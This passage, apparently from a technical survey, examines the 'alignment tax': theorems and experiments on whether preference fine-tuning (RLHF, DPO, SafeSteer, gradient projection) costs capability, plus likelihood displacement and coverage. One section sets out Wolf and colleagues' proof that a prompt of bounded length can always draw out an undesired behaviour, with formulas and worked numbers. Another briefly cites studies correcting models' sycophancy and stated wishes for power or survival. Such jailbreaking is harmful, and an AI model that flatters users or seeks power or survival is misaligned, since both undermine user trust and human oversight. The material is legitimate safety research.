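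Some loss can be unavoidable when the safety and task data share prompts. Suppose both data sets contain only the same single prompt, and the safety data call for a refusal 90% of the time while the task data call for one 10% of the time. With c = 1, the best compromise refuses half the time and has a gap of 0.37 nats on each objective. A larger network wouldn't reduce these gaps. The theorem gives only an upper limit, which here is 1.76 nats, well above the actual gap.

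The second setting needs no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's. The safety gap can then grow by at most Lε, where L bounds how steeply the safety loss changes near the aligned model. Where the safety loss is nearly flat, the weights can move far with little increase in it. Chen and colleagues state that the task loss improves by at least the squared length of the task gradient divided by twice a curvature constant. This holds only if ε is large enough to allow a full step of the gradient divided by that constant, a condition missing from their theorem. For example, with a task loss of θ²/2, a starting point of θ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the stated bound puts the task gap at zero, but the smallest reachable gap is 0.405.

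All four theorems are upper limits on loss, so none of them proves that a model must lose anything, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The experiments, on Llama-2-7B, also provide little evidence about safety in the usual sense, because the "safety" data were Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. The results do fit the theory's account of data. Proxy answers written by GPT-4 preserved the original behaviour better than answers to the same prompts from an older model. A code-editing data set, which shares little with Orca, had the smallest task gap. Restricting the weights preserved alignment well but limited how well the model learned the task.

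### When the gradients conflict

Training changes the weights in small steps, so a first-order approximation shows when alignment could reduce a capability. Let g_a be the gradient of the alignment loss and g_c the gradient of a loss that measures the capability. A step of size η against g_a changes the capability loss by about −η⟨g_a, g_c⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. The capability therefore improves if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and worsens only if they point in broadly opposite directions.

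*The Alignment Trap* (2025) asserts that, at high capability, alignment generally requires sacrificing capability. Its only support is a proof sketch, which claims that capability depends on broad patterns while safety requires sharp, arbitrary exceptions that further training smooths away. But many capabilities also require sharp exceptions, such as irregular verbs, and the sketch gives no reason why a network would keep those and lose the ones needed for safety. The paper also notes that with four bits of input, only one of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no policies is perfectly safe. But a policy that answers every question correctly is just as rare, and training doesn't pick policies at random.

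Sun and colleagues propose removing the conflict from each step. Their method computes gradients on small samples of general-ability data and subtracts from every alignment gradient the part that lies in the space spanned by those gradients. For example, let the alignment gradient be g_a = (3, 4) and the capability gradient be g_c = (−1, 0). An ordinary step with learning rate η lowers the alignment loss by 25η and raises the capability loss by 3η. Projection leaves (0, 4), which lowers the alignment loss by 16η and leaves the capability loss unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that no other step of the same length reduces the alignment loss faster while leaving the reference losses unchanged to first order. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection in reinforcement learning and claim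 to prove that it preserves the model's core capabilities while allowing alignment to improve.

Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers the chosen reference losses, for small steps near the current weights. It doesn't cover benchmark scores or abilities that the reference data leave out. In their DPO experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the protected space had two dimensions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. When they followed supervised safety training with DPO, projection restored almost all of the lost instruction-following ability, but the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was lower with projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%).

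The protected directions also go out of date as the weights change. With DPO alone, recomputing them every five steps kept the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, at 3.35%, about where it started. Computing them only once gave 1.50%, no better than using no projection.

Springer and colleagues give a reason to expect alignment training to reduce capability. A model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, shows how this can happen. The capability loss is y²/2, and alignment training minimises −x − xy. The first step changes only x, which doesn't affect capability. But as x grows, training starts to change y too. After a short training time t, y is about t²/2 and the capability loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Projecting the capability gradient out of the alignment updates doesn't help if that gradient is computed at the start,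 where it is zero. Computed slightly later, the gradient would point along y, and projecting it out would stop the change in y.

Their theorem proves this fourth-power growth for safety lost when an aligned model learns something else. It assumes that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, that the new training starts almost at right angles to them, and that the curvature of the new loss bends the training path towards them. Their experiments support the first condition, but they found the curvature in the third too computationally demanding to calculate. They also observe that general capabilities tend to survive fine-tuning better than safeguards do, so capabilities may not collapse in the same way when a model is aligned, which is the case that matters for the alignment tax.

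### A geometric tax rate

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, built a formal theory of the tax from similar geometry, using the model's internal representations in place of its weights. Alignment shifts the representation by a vector of length at most B, a limit that stands in for the KL penalty. Safety is one direction in this space and a capability is another. If the angle between them is α, the largest safety gain S compatible with a capability change C is

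S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate τ as cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. For several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. With capabilities held fixed, safety can still rise by B√(1 − τ), where B is the most it could rise under an unrestricted shift. At τ = 0.36, that is 80% of B.

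Squaring the cosine discards its sign, which determines whether there is a tax at all. The tax rate τ is 0.36 both when cos α = 0.6 and when cos α = −0.6, but a shift that aims only at safety raises the capability by 0.6B in the first case and lowers it by 0.6B in the second. At α = 0, the formula reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off and reads τ = 1 as meaning that every safety gain requires a capability loss. For a single capability, the loss is unavoidable only at α = 180°. A corollary on "negative tax" does allow for capability gains that add to safety, but τ alone doesn't show whether capability rises or falls.

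Young acknowledges that the theory assumes linear representations, holds only near the base model and uses one average shift for all inputs. The last assumption matters a good deal because a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests but otherwise behave as before changes more on some prompts than on others. Young reports no experiments and presents the theory's agreement with earlier findings as illustration, not evidence.

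### What would make a cost unavoidable?

A base model that is already perfect at a task can't get better at it. Only one distribution is perfect for log-loss, so any change increases the loss. When a task is scored only on correctness, many distributions are perfect, and a policy can move among them without performing worse, as in the example with 100 wordings. Even for log-loss, the first small changes do little harm, because the loss is flat at its minimum. In the two-response example, the log-loss on base-model text rises by about a tenth as much as the reward at λ = 5, and by more than four fifths as much at λ = 0.5.

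A model's fixed capacity could force a loss of capability even if no prompt called for conflicting answers. Preference fine-tuning doesn't normally enlarge the network, so if every weight were already fully used, new behaviour would have to displace old. Chen and colleagues assume this problem doesn't arise. Young models it by assuming that unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. Under that assumption, m capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions this is 0.024, which reduces the safety gain available without losing capability by about 1%. The effect persists in larger models only if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to d. Young notes that real models learn structured representations, not random ones, so these figures depend heavily on the assumption of random directions.

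Conflict between objectives makes a loss of capability unavoidable only under a fairly strict condition. To first order, some small change improves alignment without harming any of a given list of capabilities, unless the alignment direction is a sum, with non-negative weights, of the directions that harm them. The theory does not show that base models meet this condition when preference fine-tuning begins. For some abilities, the conflict is deliberate. In one of Young's examples, advanced chemistry, the knowledge needed for legitimate work may also help someone make a dangerous compound. A developer who wants the model to be unable to help make such compounds may have to give up some of its ability to help with legitimate work, however large the model is.

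## What capability cost has been measured?

The theory leaves open whether aligning a particular model must reduce its abilities, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments. A measured loss shows that one training recipe harmed one model, and another recipe might have avoided the harm. A training run with no measured loss is better evidence about whether a loss is unavoidable, because it puts an upper limit on how large that loss can be. But that limit applies only to the model, degree of alignment and tasks in the experiment, and benchmarks cover a small part of what a language model can do.

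### The first measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports an early measurement for a very light form of alignment, a prompt that presents the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The researchers compared the scores of models fine-tuned on code with and without the prompt. Small models did significantly worse with it, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly at every model size. Forgetting can't explain these losses, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers suggest that the prompt may confuse small models.

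After RLHF changed its weights, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a description) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most, but not all, of these losses by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and therefore regarded RLHF as a low-tax technique.

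*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that RLHF improved performance on almost all its language benchmarks and was fully compatible with training for Python coding and summarisation. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), the effect in that work depended on whether a model had more than about 10 billion parameters. RLHF made smaller models somewhat less capable, but it improved the scores of the 13 and 52 billion parameter models on tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

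OpenLLaMA-3B is well below that line, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports pronounced losses when the team trained it with existing RLHF algorithms. Techniques that reduced the forgetting often also reduced what RLHF had achieved. The best trade-off among the many methods compared came from simply averaging the weights before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after

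The value of a ranges from 0, which restores the old model, to 1, which keeps the new one. Averaging different layers gave quite different trade-offs, so the team proposed a version in which a varies between layers.

### Adding safety with DPO

Several recent experiments start from models that their developers have already aligned, so they measure the cost of one more stage of training. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples derived from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one after the other. They compared their gradient projection with three common remedies: averaging the weights, training only a small add-on to the network (LoRA), and mixing in 10,000 general examples. For DPO on the Llama model, the results were:

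| Training | StrongREJECT (resisting harmful requests) | IFEval (following checkable instructions) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.90 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.25 |
| DPO, weights averaged | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.27 |
| DPO, LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 0.62 |
| DPO, general data mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 2.59 |
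| DPO, gradient projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.05 |

Plain DPO lowered the model's IFEval score by 26 points. Mixing in general data recovered most of that loss but cancelled nearly the whole safety gain, so its small remaining loss is poor evidence that a model can be made safer without losing much capability. Averaging recovered 85% of the IFEval loss and kept 40% of the StrongREJECT gain. Projection recovered about the same share of the loss and kept 71% of the gain.

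Much of the capability loss came from the training method. Supervised fine-tuning brought the same Llama model to 97.3 on StrongREJECT, nearly the same as DPO, and lowered its IFEval score by only 10 points. The supervised model also beat the DPO model on the other three safety tests. So at least 16 of the 26 points that DPO lost were not necessary for that level of safety. Plain DPO also lowered the model's score on one of the safety tests, which concerns stereotypes, from 89.9 to 70.3.

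On the Qwen model, DPO lowered the IFEval score by 1 point, compared with 7 for supervised training. But DPO raised Qwen's StrongREJECT score only from 44.8 to 63.6, while supervised training raised it to 90.5. Capability losses are comparable only at equal safety, so Canale defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. On Qwen, DPO with projection did better than plain DPO on both safety and capability. It scored 72.6 on StrongREJECT and 34.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 31.3% on GPQA for plain DPO and 34.2% for the original model.

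Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" that rises from 19.7% to 33.0% when projection is added to supervised training followed by DPO on Llama. This is the mean relative change over ten benchmarks, so a rise on SimpleQA from 0.28% to 3.28% correct greatly affects it. Without SimpleQA, the plain method would average 31.4% and projection 28.6%. The paper advises readers to rely on the individual scores, which favour projection on instruction following (57.7 against 43.3) and plain training on two of the four safety tests.

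Projection also takes more computation. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, though training with general data mixed in took over four hours.

### Methods with almost no measured loss

Li, An and colleagues (2026) claim in *SafeSteer* that their method "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax". SafeSteer is a form of distillation, not preference tuning. It adds a fixed vector to the internal activations of a copy of the model, which makes the copy refuse every request, even harmless ones. It then finds the 50 tokens that this vector promotes most consistently, and trains the original model on 100 harmful prompts to imitate the copy's probabilities for only those tokens.

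The comparison is also useful for preference tuning because the same tests covered several other methods. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over seven test sets. Capability is the average score on MMLU, two mathematics tests, a coding test and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a weak older model.

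| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: capability | Llama-3-8B: attack success (%) | Llama-3-8B: capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.59 | 68.90 | 3.75 | 63.64 |
| DPO-Mix | 8.89 | 61.44 | 15.76 | 61.20 |
| BFPO | 3.75 | 69.48 | 2.49 | 63.02 |
| Null-space projection | 4.68 | 68.86 | 3.75 | 63.08 |
| W-DOOR | 8.93 | 54.21 | 3.67 | 37.82 |
| SafeSteer | 1.48 | 69.17 | 3.54 | 63.18 |

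DPO-Mix trains on equal shares of helpfulness and safety preferences. It made both Llama and Qwen less safe and lowered their AlpacaEval scores, from 96 to 79 for Llama and from 96 to 59 for Qwen. Since safety also fell, the capability loss can hardly be the result of trading capability for safety. The loss also did not extend to every benchmark. Both models gained about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their MMLU scores barely changed.

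BFPO is also a preference-based method, but it depends on mixing in large amounts of general data. It made both models somewhat safer and changed average capability by about 0.6 points, up for Qwen and down for Llama. This is the comparison's most direct evidence that preference tuning can add some safety with almost no measured loss of capability. On Llama, W-DOOR and SafeSteer ended with nearly the same attack success, but their capability scores differed by 25 points. With W-DOOR, the GSM8K score fell from 66.3 to 1.4. Because safety was almost equal, the difference must come from how the two methods train the model.

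The null-space method of Niu and colleagues preserved capability but made neither of these two models safer. On Qwen3-4B, one of the two other models in the comparison, it reduced attack success from 2.87% to 1.18%.

SafeSteer's own results are good, though "eliminates" is too strong. Across the four models, average capability changed by −0.75 to +0.27 points, but the AlpacaEval score fell on every model, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The models were also already fairly safe, with attack success between 2.9% and 5.3%, and SafeSteer reduced it by only 0.2 to 3.1 points. These results therefore don't show how much capability a model would lose if its safety improved by a larger amount.

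Differences this small are hard to interpret because a true loss of one point would often look the same as no loss. SafeSteer reduced Qwen3-4B's coding score from 92.07 to 90.85, a difference of two problems out of the 164 in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

None of these experiments used a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. By mid-2025, the "safety tax" reported for such models had its own section in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Sun and colleagues compared their method with STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before answering. On Qwen2.5-7B, STAIR raised the StrongREJECT score from 44.8 to 78.3, but the IFEval score fell from 64.3 to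 27.0. Some of that fall may come from the written-out reasoning itself, which can break instructions about length or layout. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 3.3% to 4.6%.

### Does the cost shrink in larger models?

The early Anthropic results suggest that the capability cost shrinks as models get larger, and Sun and colleagues' DPO runs on three sizes of Qwen2.5 seem to show the same pattern. The loss on IFEval was 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. However, the smallest model also gained about twice as much on StrongREJECT as the other two, so it had changed more. With supervised training, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, which shows no trend with size.

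Canale measured something different, the amount of training needed to correct a fault in models of different sizes. The experiments used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a small low-rank adapter trained on corrective examples, not RLHF. Each fault had a fixed target. For truthfulness, for instance, the model had to choose the false answer on at most 10% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A run counted as a success only if MMLU accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Canale registered the targets and the analysis in advance, then fitted

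compute needed = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters. Training on one example takes compute in proportion to N, so α = 1 means that every size needs the same number of examples. Below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with the model.

For truthfulness, the exponent α was −0.05, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.33 after adjustment for several simultaneous tests. For stated dispositions, such as a wish for power or survival, it was 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65), which means that a model ten times larger needs three times the compute and about a third as many examples. For sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a view the user has just stated, it was 0.89, but the interval (0.52 to 1.27) was too wide to show whether larger models need more or fewer examples. Before correction, sycophancy rose from 61% of answers in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet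 two later runs on the 72-billion-parameter model met the target after at most 256 examples, so a fault that grows with model size can still be corrected with few examples.

Canale also reanalysed public data on Pythia text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial inputs. The compute needed to cut attack success to 10% grew as N^0.60. Accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within 2 points, and all 16 runs met the target.

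The capability guard affected the smallest models most. Qwen2.5-0.5B met its target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and dispositions because it lost capability while being corrected. In a replication on Qwen3, the 0.6-billion-parameter model never met either target. These results fit the older finding that small models lose more capability when aligned. But MMLU served only as a pass-or-fail check, so the exponents describe training effort, not the size of the capability loss. Successful runs lost at most 2 points on MMLU, and other abilities were not measured.

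The favourable exponents also may not hold for larger models. Larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction (12% in the largest against 53% in the smallest), so they started closer to the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own initial error rate, the truthfulness exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00. The slopes also became steeper with model size. In exploratory fits, the local exponent at 72 billion parameters was 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions, both with wide intervals.

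Canale proves that such steepening is expected if the total effort is a sum of power laws. For example, if the effort is √N + 0.1N, with N in billions of parameters, the local exponent is 0.55 at one billion parameters and 0.75 at 100 billion, and it approaches 1 as N grows. A single power law fitted to small models would therefore underestimate the effort required for large ones.

### The claim that the tax disappears with model width

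*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) uses "alignment tax" for a pattern among base models of different sizes. In the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fall as HellaSwag scores rise, with a correlation of −0.989. In larger models from several other families, the two scores rise together. These results describe how abilities change as pretraining scales up, so they don't measure how much capability a given model loses through preference tuning.

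Amin then divides both scores by the model's width (the length of its internal vectors) relative to a reference width of 512. The correlation becomes +0.963 for Pythia and also turns positive in the four other model families tested. Amin concludes that the tax is an artifact of ignoring width, and that wider models would reduce or remove it.

Dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself produce a positive correlation between them. Suppose three models with relative widths of 1, 4 and 10 score 30, 45 and 60 on reasoning and 25, 23 and 21 on truthfulness. The correlation is exactly −1. Dividing by width changes the reasoning scores to 30, 11.25 and 6 and the truthfulness scores to 25, 5.75 and 2.1. The correlation is then +0.998, even though the larger models still give less truthful answers.

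Amin acknowledges this problem and points to separate evidence. In Pythia-1B, the similarity between the internal representations of reasoning and of truthfulness falls from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and a wider output layer raises it to 0.805. This evidence avoids the shared denominator, but it concerns internal similarity at one model size. In the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models, the ordinary output layer increased the similarity. A more direct test would be to train models of different widths with the same data and number of parameters, and compare their raw scores.

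One of Amin's comparisons does involve post-training. In a Gemma-4 model with 4 billion parameters, the same kind of internal similarity rose from 0.871 after pretraining to 0.952 after RLHF. If this similarity tracks performance at all, the increase would suggest that capability rose rather than fell.

### Lost variety and calibration

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that a model can keep its benchmark accuracy after post-training but lose calibration. A model can also keep its accuracy but lose variety in what it writes. Preference collapse, the loss of minority answers, is a mild form of this loss of variety. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) documented a much more severe form, in which a model learns to rank answers almost perfectly but can no longer write them.

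One study trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compared the responses' average log-probability per token, with no reference model. On 600 new lists, the trained model identified the best response 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

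The cause is that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of good and bad responses. If training lowers the average log-probability per token of a good response from −1 to −31, and that of a bad one from −3 to −33, the difference is still 2 and the loss is unchanged, but the model will almost never write either response. The lost probability has to go to other tokens. In the collapsed models, the team traced this to a single vector that training had added to the internal state at every position, for both good and bad responses. Adding that vector to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not.

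The collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, though some needed up to six times the standard amount of training. In most of them, one token came to dominate the output. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B instead cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash", which suggests that the narrow subject of the data had some influence. But collapse also occurred on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. Across 17 runs on it, the better a model ranked new responses, the less often two public reward models scored its text above the base model's, so selecting models by ranking accuracy alone would have favored those that did worst on this comparison.

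Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times the standard training, although the shared vector also grew. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's reference model is not what protects it. The team attributes DPO's stability to the fact that, at its usual setting, it stops pushing two responses apart at a much smaller per-token margin. SimPO, a popular variant that also scores responses by average log-probability, collapsed on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 when the team started from base models and trained all the weights for three times the standard amount. When the team started from a public instruction-tuned model and used SimPO's official settings, the vector grew but the model still wrote normally.

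The team prevented the collapse while still training on ranking data. They changed the loss to ignore the shared vector and added a penalty on the vector's growth. This worked in all four base models they tested, with up to three times the standard amount of training.

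## Can fine-tuning remove or add a behaviour?

Developers often want preference fine-tuning to eliminate some kinds of answers, such as instructions for a dangerous act, or to produce answers that the base model almost never gives. The optimal policy π_opt limits both, because it multiplies each response's base probability by a positive, finite number.

### What the exact optimum allows

Suppose a base model gives a harmful response with probability 0.001, and its reward is 5 lower than that of every other response. At λ = 0.5, π_opt multiplies the harmful response's odds by e^(−10), which lowers its probability to about 5 in 100 million. Halving λ to 0.25 lowers it to about 2 in a trillion. As long as λ is positive and the reward gap is finite, the probability never reaches zero.

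The KL penalty does little to prevent complete removal, though. A policy that never gave the response, and kept the others in proportion, would be only log(1/0.999), or 0.001 nats, from the base model. Its value on the RLHF objective would be about 0.00000002 below the optimum. A network can't reduce the response's probability to zero because its last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, but a filter on the outputs can.

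Adding a behaviour takes much more KL divergence from the base model than removing one. Raising a response's probability from p to 1 takes log(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for a response that the base model gives one time in a million. Making that response appear half the time takes 6.2 nats. If it has a reward advantage of 5, π_opt gives it 2% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.25. Here p is the total probability of the behaviour, which may be spread over many wordings. Teaching a model to be polite can therefore take few nats, even though any particular 200-token answer is extremely improbable.

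### A theorem about adversarial prompts

A behaviour that is very rare on ordinary prompts may be common after an unusual one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings it out. The paper gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness, and measures a model by the average score of the next sentence it produces.

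Their main assumption is that the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an undesired component with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. After every prompt, the average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ. The two components must also stay distinguishable. If one takes text from P₋ and compares the two components' predictions for the next sentence, the average KL divergence between them must exceed d nats, however long the text already is. (The paper writes β for d.)

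For any ε > 0, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which component the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the odds of P₋ after a prompt are its original odds times the ratio of the prompt's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊. Distinguishability guarantees that, for every n, some prompt of n sentences makes this ratio at least e^(dn). The ratio can therefore grow exponentially with prompt length, while α determines only the original odds.

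The required prompt grows fairly slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences for a behaviour with a weight of one in a million and 6.3 for one in a trillion. Choosing the best-behaved of n responses adds log(n)/d sentences to the required prompt, or 1.4 for n = 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to π_opt. Suppose the base model is such a mixture and each component gives only its own kind of response. A reward gap of 5 at λ = 0.5 lowers the log-odds of an undesired response by 10 on every prompt. At d = 5, adding two sentences to the prompt can cancel this reduction.

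### Are language models mixtures of this kind?

One can split any distribution into two parts, so calling a model a mixture assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the undesired part keeps a fixed weight and remains undesired after every prompt. Consider a model that produces a bad sentence one time in 1,000, whatever the prompt. A component that always produced bad sentences could have a weight of at most 0.001^n in texts of n sentences, which falls below any fixed positive α as n grows. A behaviour can therefore have a positive probability without being open to this kind of attack.

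Real models respond strongly to context, so that example is also unrealistic. Whether a guarantee applies to them depends on how persistent their undesired behaviour is once it starts. Wolf and colleagues show that a guarantee still holds if d shrinks slowly as the text gets longer, although the required prompt length then grows as a power of log(1/α). The guarantee no longer holds if the total evidence that a prompt can supply levels off. The required prompt may also be too long for a finite context window.

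The evidence for the assumptions is indirect, because nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model. The researchers instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used it to stand in for P₋, with the original standing in for P₊. The two models stayed at least 20 nats per sentence apart. But one had been trained to differ from the other, so this shows that two separate models can be distinguishable, not that the chat model contains both components. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers estimated from how the chat model's predictions approached the stand-in's that the chat model's behaviour should change after about three sentences, and it changed at about that length.

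The team also trained a linear classifier on LLaMA 7B's internal representations, which separated desired from undesired statements with an average accuracy of 95% over 100 behaviours. But a model needs to represent that difference to refuse, so the result doesn't favour a mixture over other explanations. In the appendix, the team tries to build the mixture from these representations by expanding the softmax as a power series and assigning some terms to P₋. This gives a negative probability to tokens whose score from the undesired part is negative. The construction also splits the distribution over the next token, while the theorem needs a mixture over whole texts.

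Wolf and colleagues estimated d to be about five times larger for the chat model than for a model without alignment training, and they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct. If so, an attacker could be guaranteed success with a shorter prompt after training. For example, if training lowers α from 1% to one in a million and raises d from 4 to 20, the formula's prompt length falls from 2.1 sentences to 0.9. They leave the conjecture as an open question, and the evidence for it relies on the same stand-ins.

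### What DPO does with one-sided comparisons

π_opt keeps every response possible because the rewards are finite. DPO has the same optimum only if the comparisons determine finite rewards. Suppose nine labellers out of ten prefer response A to response B. At λ = 0.5, the DPO loss is smallest when the odds of A against B are 9², or 81, times what they were in the base model. If all ten prefer A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, and no value of λ stops it. In a data set with one judgement per pair, every pair is one-sided, even where people would have disagreed.

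*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect for a single training step. DPO raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current model implies. A response that always loses never meets this condition, so each step lowers its probability further. In practice, training ends before the probability reaches zero. The scores from a reward model fitted to one-sided comparisons would also drift towards infinity, but they are still finite when its training stops, and the KL penalty then acts on those scores.

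Like the ranking loss that led to degenerate text in *ECHO*, the DPO loss doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that others lose. For example, a base model might give the preferred response A 60% of the time, the rejected response B 30% and a third response C 10%. A policy that gives A 6%, B 0.03% and C 94% lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.10, even though nobody has judged C.

Trained models behave like this. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the training loss improves. They ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

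Their explanation concerns the vectors that a network uses to score tokens. Suppose the vector for "No" is (−3, 0), for "Never" (−4, 1) and for "Yes" (3, 0). A step of size η that favours "No" over "Never" moves the network's internal state along the difference between their vectors, which is (1, −1). This changes the score of "No" by −3η, of "Never" by −5η and of "Yes" by +3η. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both because subtracting the vectors cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

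Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports displacement on test prompts, and notes that the way developers build preference data sets tends to produce pairs of similar responses.

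### Reinforcement learning can lose the best answer

Policies trained by reinforcement learning can also move far from π_opt before reaching it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. It constructs a case where the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6, the reward is correct and the gradients are exact. The average reward rises throughout training, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value, and training then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. The exponent is of order 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward.

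A small example shows how the best answer's probability begins to fall. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 17%, a slightly worse one has reward 0.95 and probability 50%, and the rest of the probability is spread over many answers with reward 0. The average reward is 0.645. REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average. The second-best answer's score rises more because that answer is about three times as likely as the best one. A step of size η therefore raises the second-best answer's log-probability by 0.066η and lowers the best answer's by 0.026η.

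A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent the fall. Huang and colleagues prove that repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest policy helps, because each stage can then use a strong penalty while the stages together still reach the optimum. The proof covers models that train only a final layer on fixed features.

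### How good must the base model already be?

Best-of-N can return a good answer only if at least one of the base model's N samples is good, so its success depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage relative to a comparison policy π that performs the task well. Its coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from π is at least N times as likely under π as under the base model. The paper proves that best-of-N does nearly as well as π with about N samples if and only if this probability is small.

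The log-loss that pretraining minimises can be a poor measure of coverage. Suppose one in 1,000 responses in the pretraining data is of a type to which the model gives zero probability. The KL divergence from the data to the model is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of responses. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the KL divergence kept falling.

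For methods that learn from rewards, the coverage requirement affects computation more than feedback. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage by the largest ratio π_opt(y|x)/π_base(y|x). The number of reward judgements an algorithm needs doesn't have to grow with this ratio, but the number of responses it must sample grows with it, up to a ceiling set by λ, unless the algorithm collects rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

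The proof uses a case with one high-reward response that the base model rarely gives. An algorithm can find this response by sampling from the base model until it appears, or by searching over parameter settings, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters. If π_opt almost always gives a response that the base model gives one time in a million, sampling takes about a million draws. The theorem applies to algorithms that can discover responses only by sampling from the model. A developer who already knows a good response can write it down and train the model on it.

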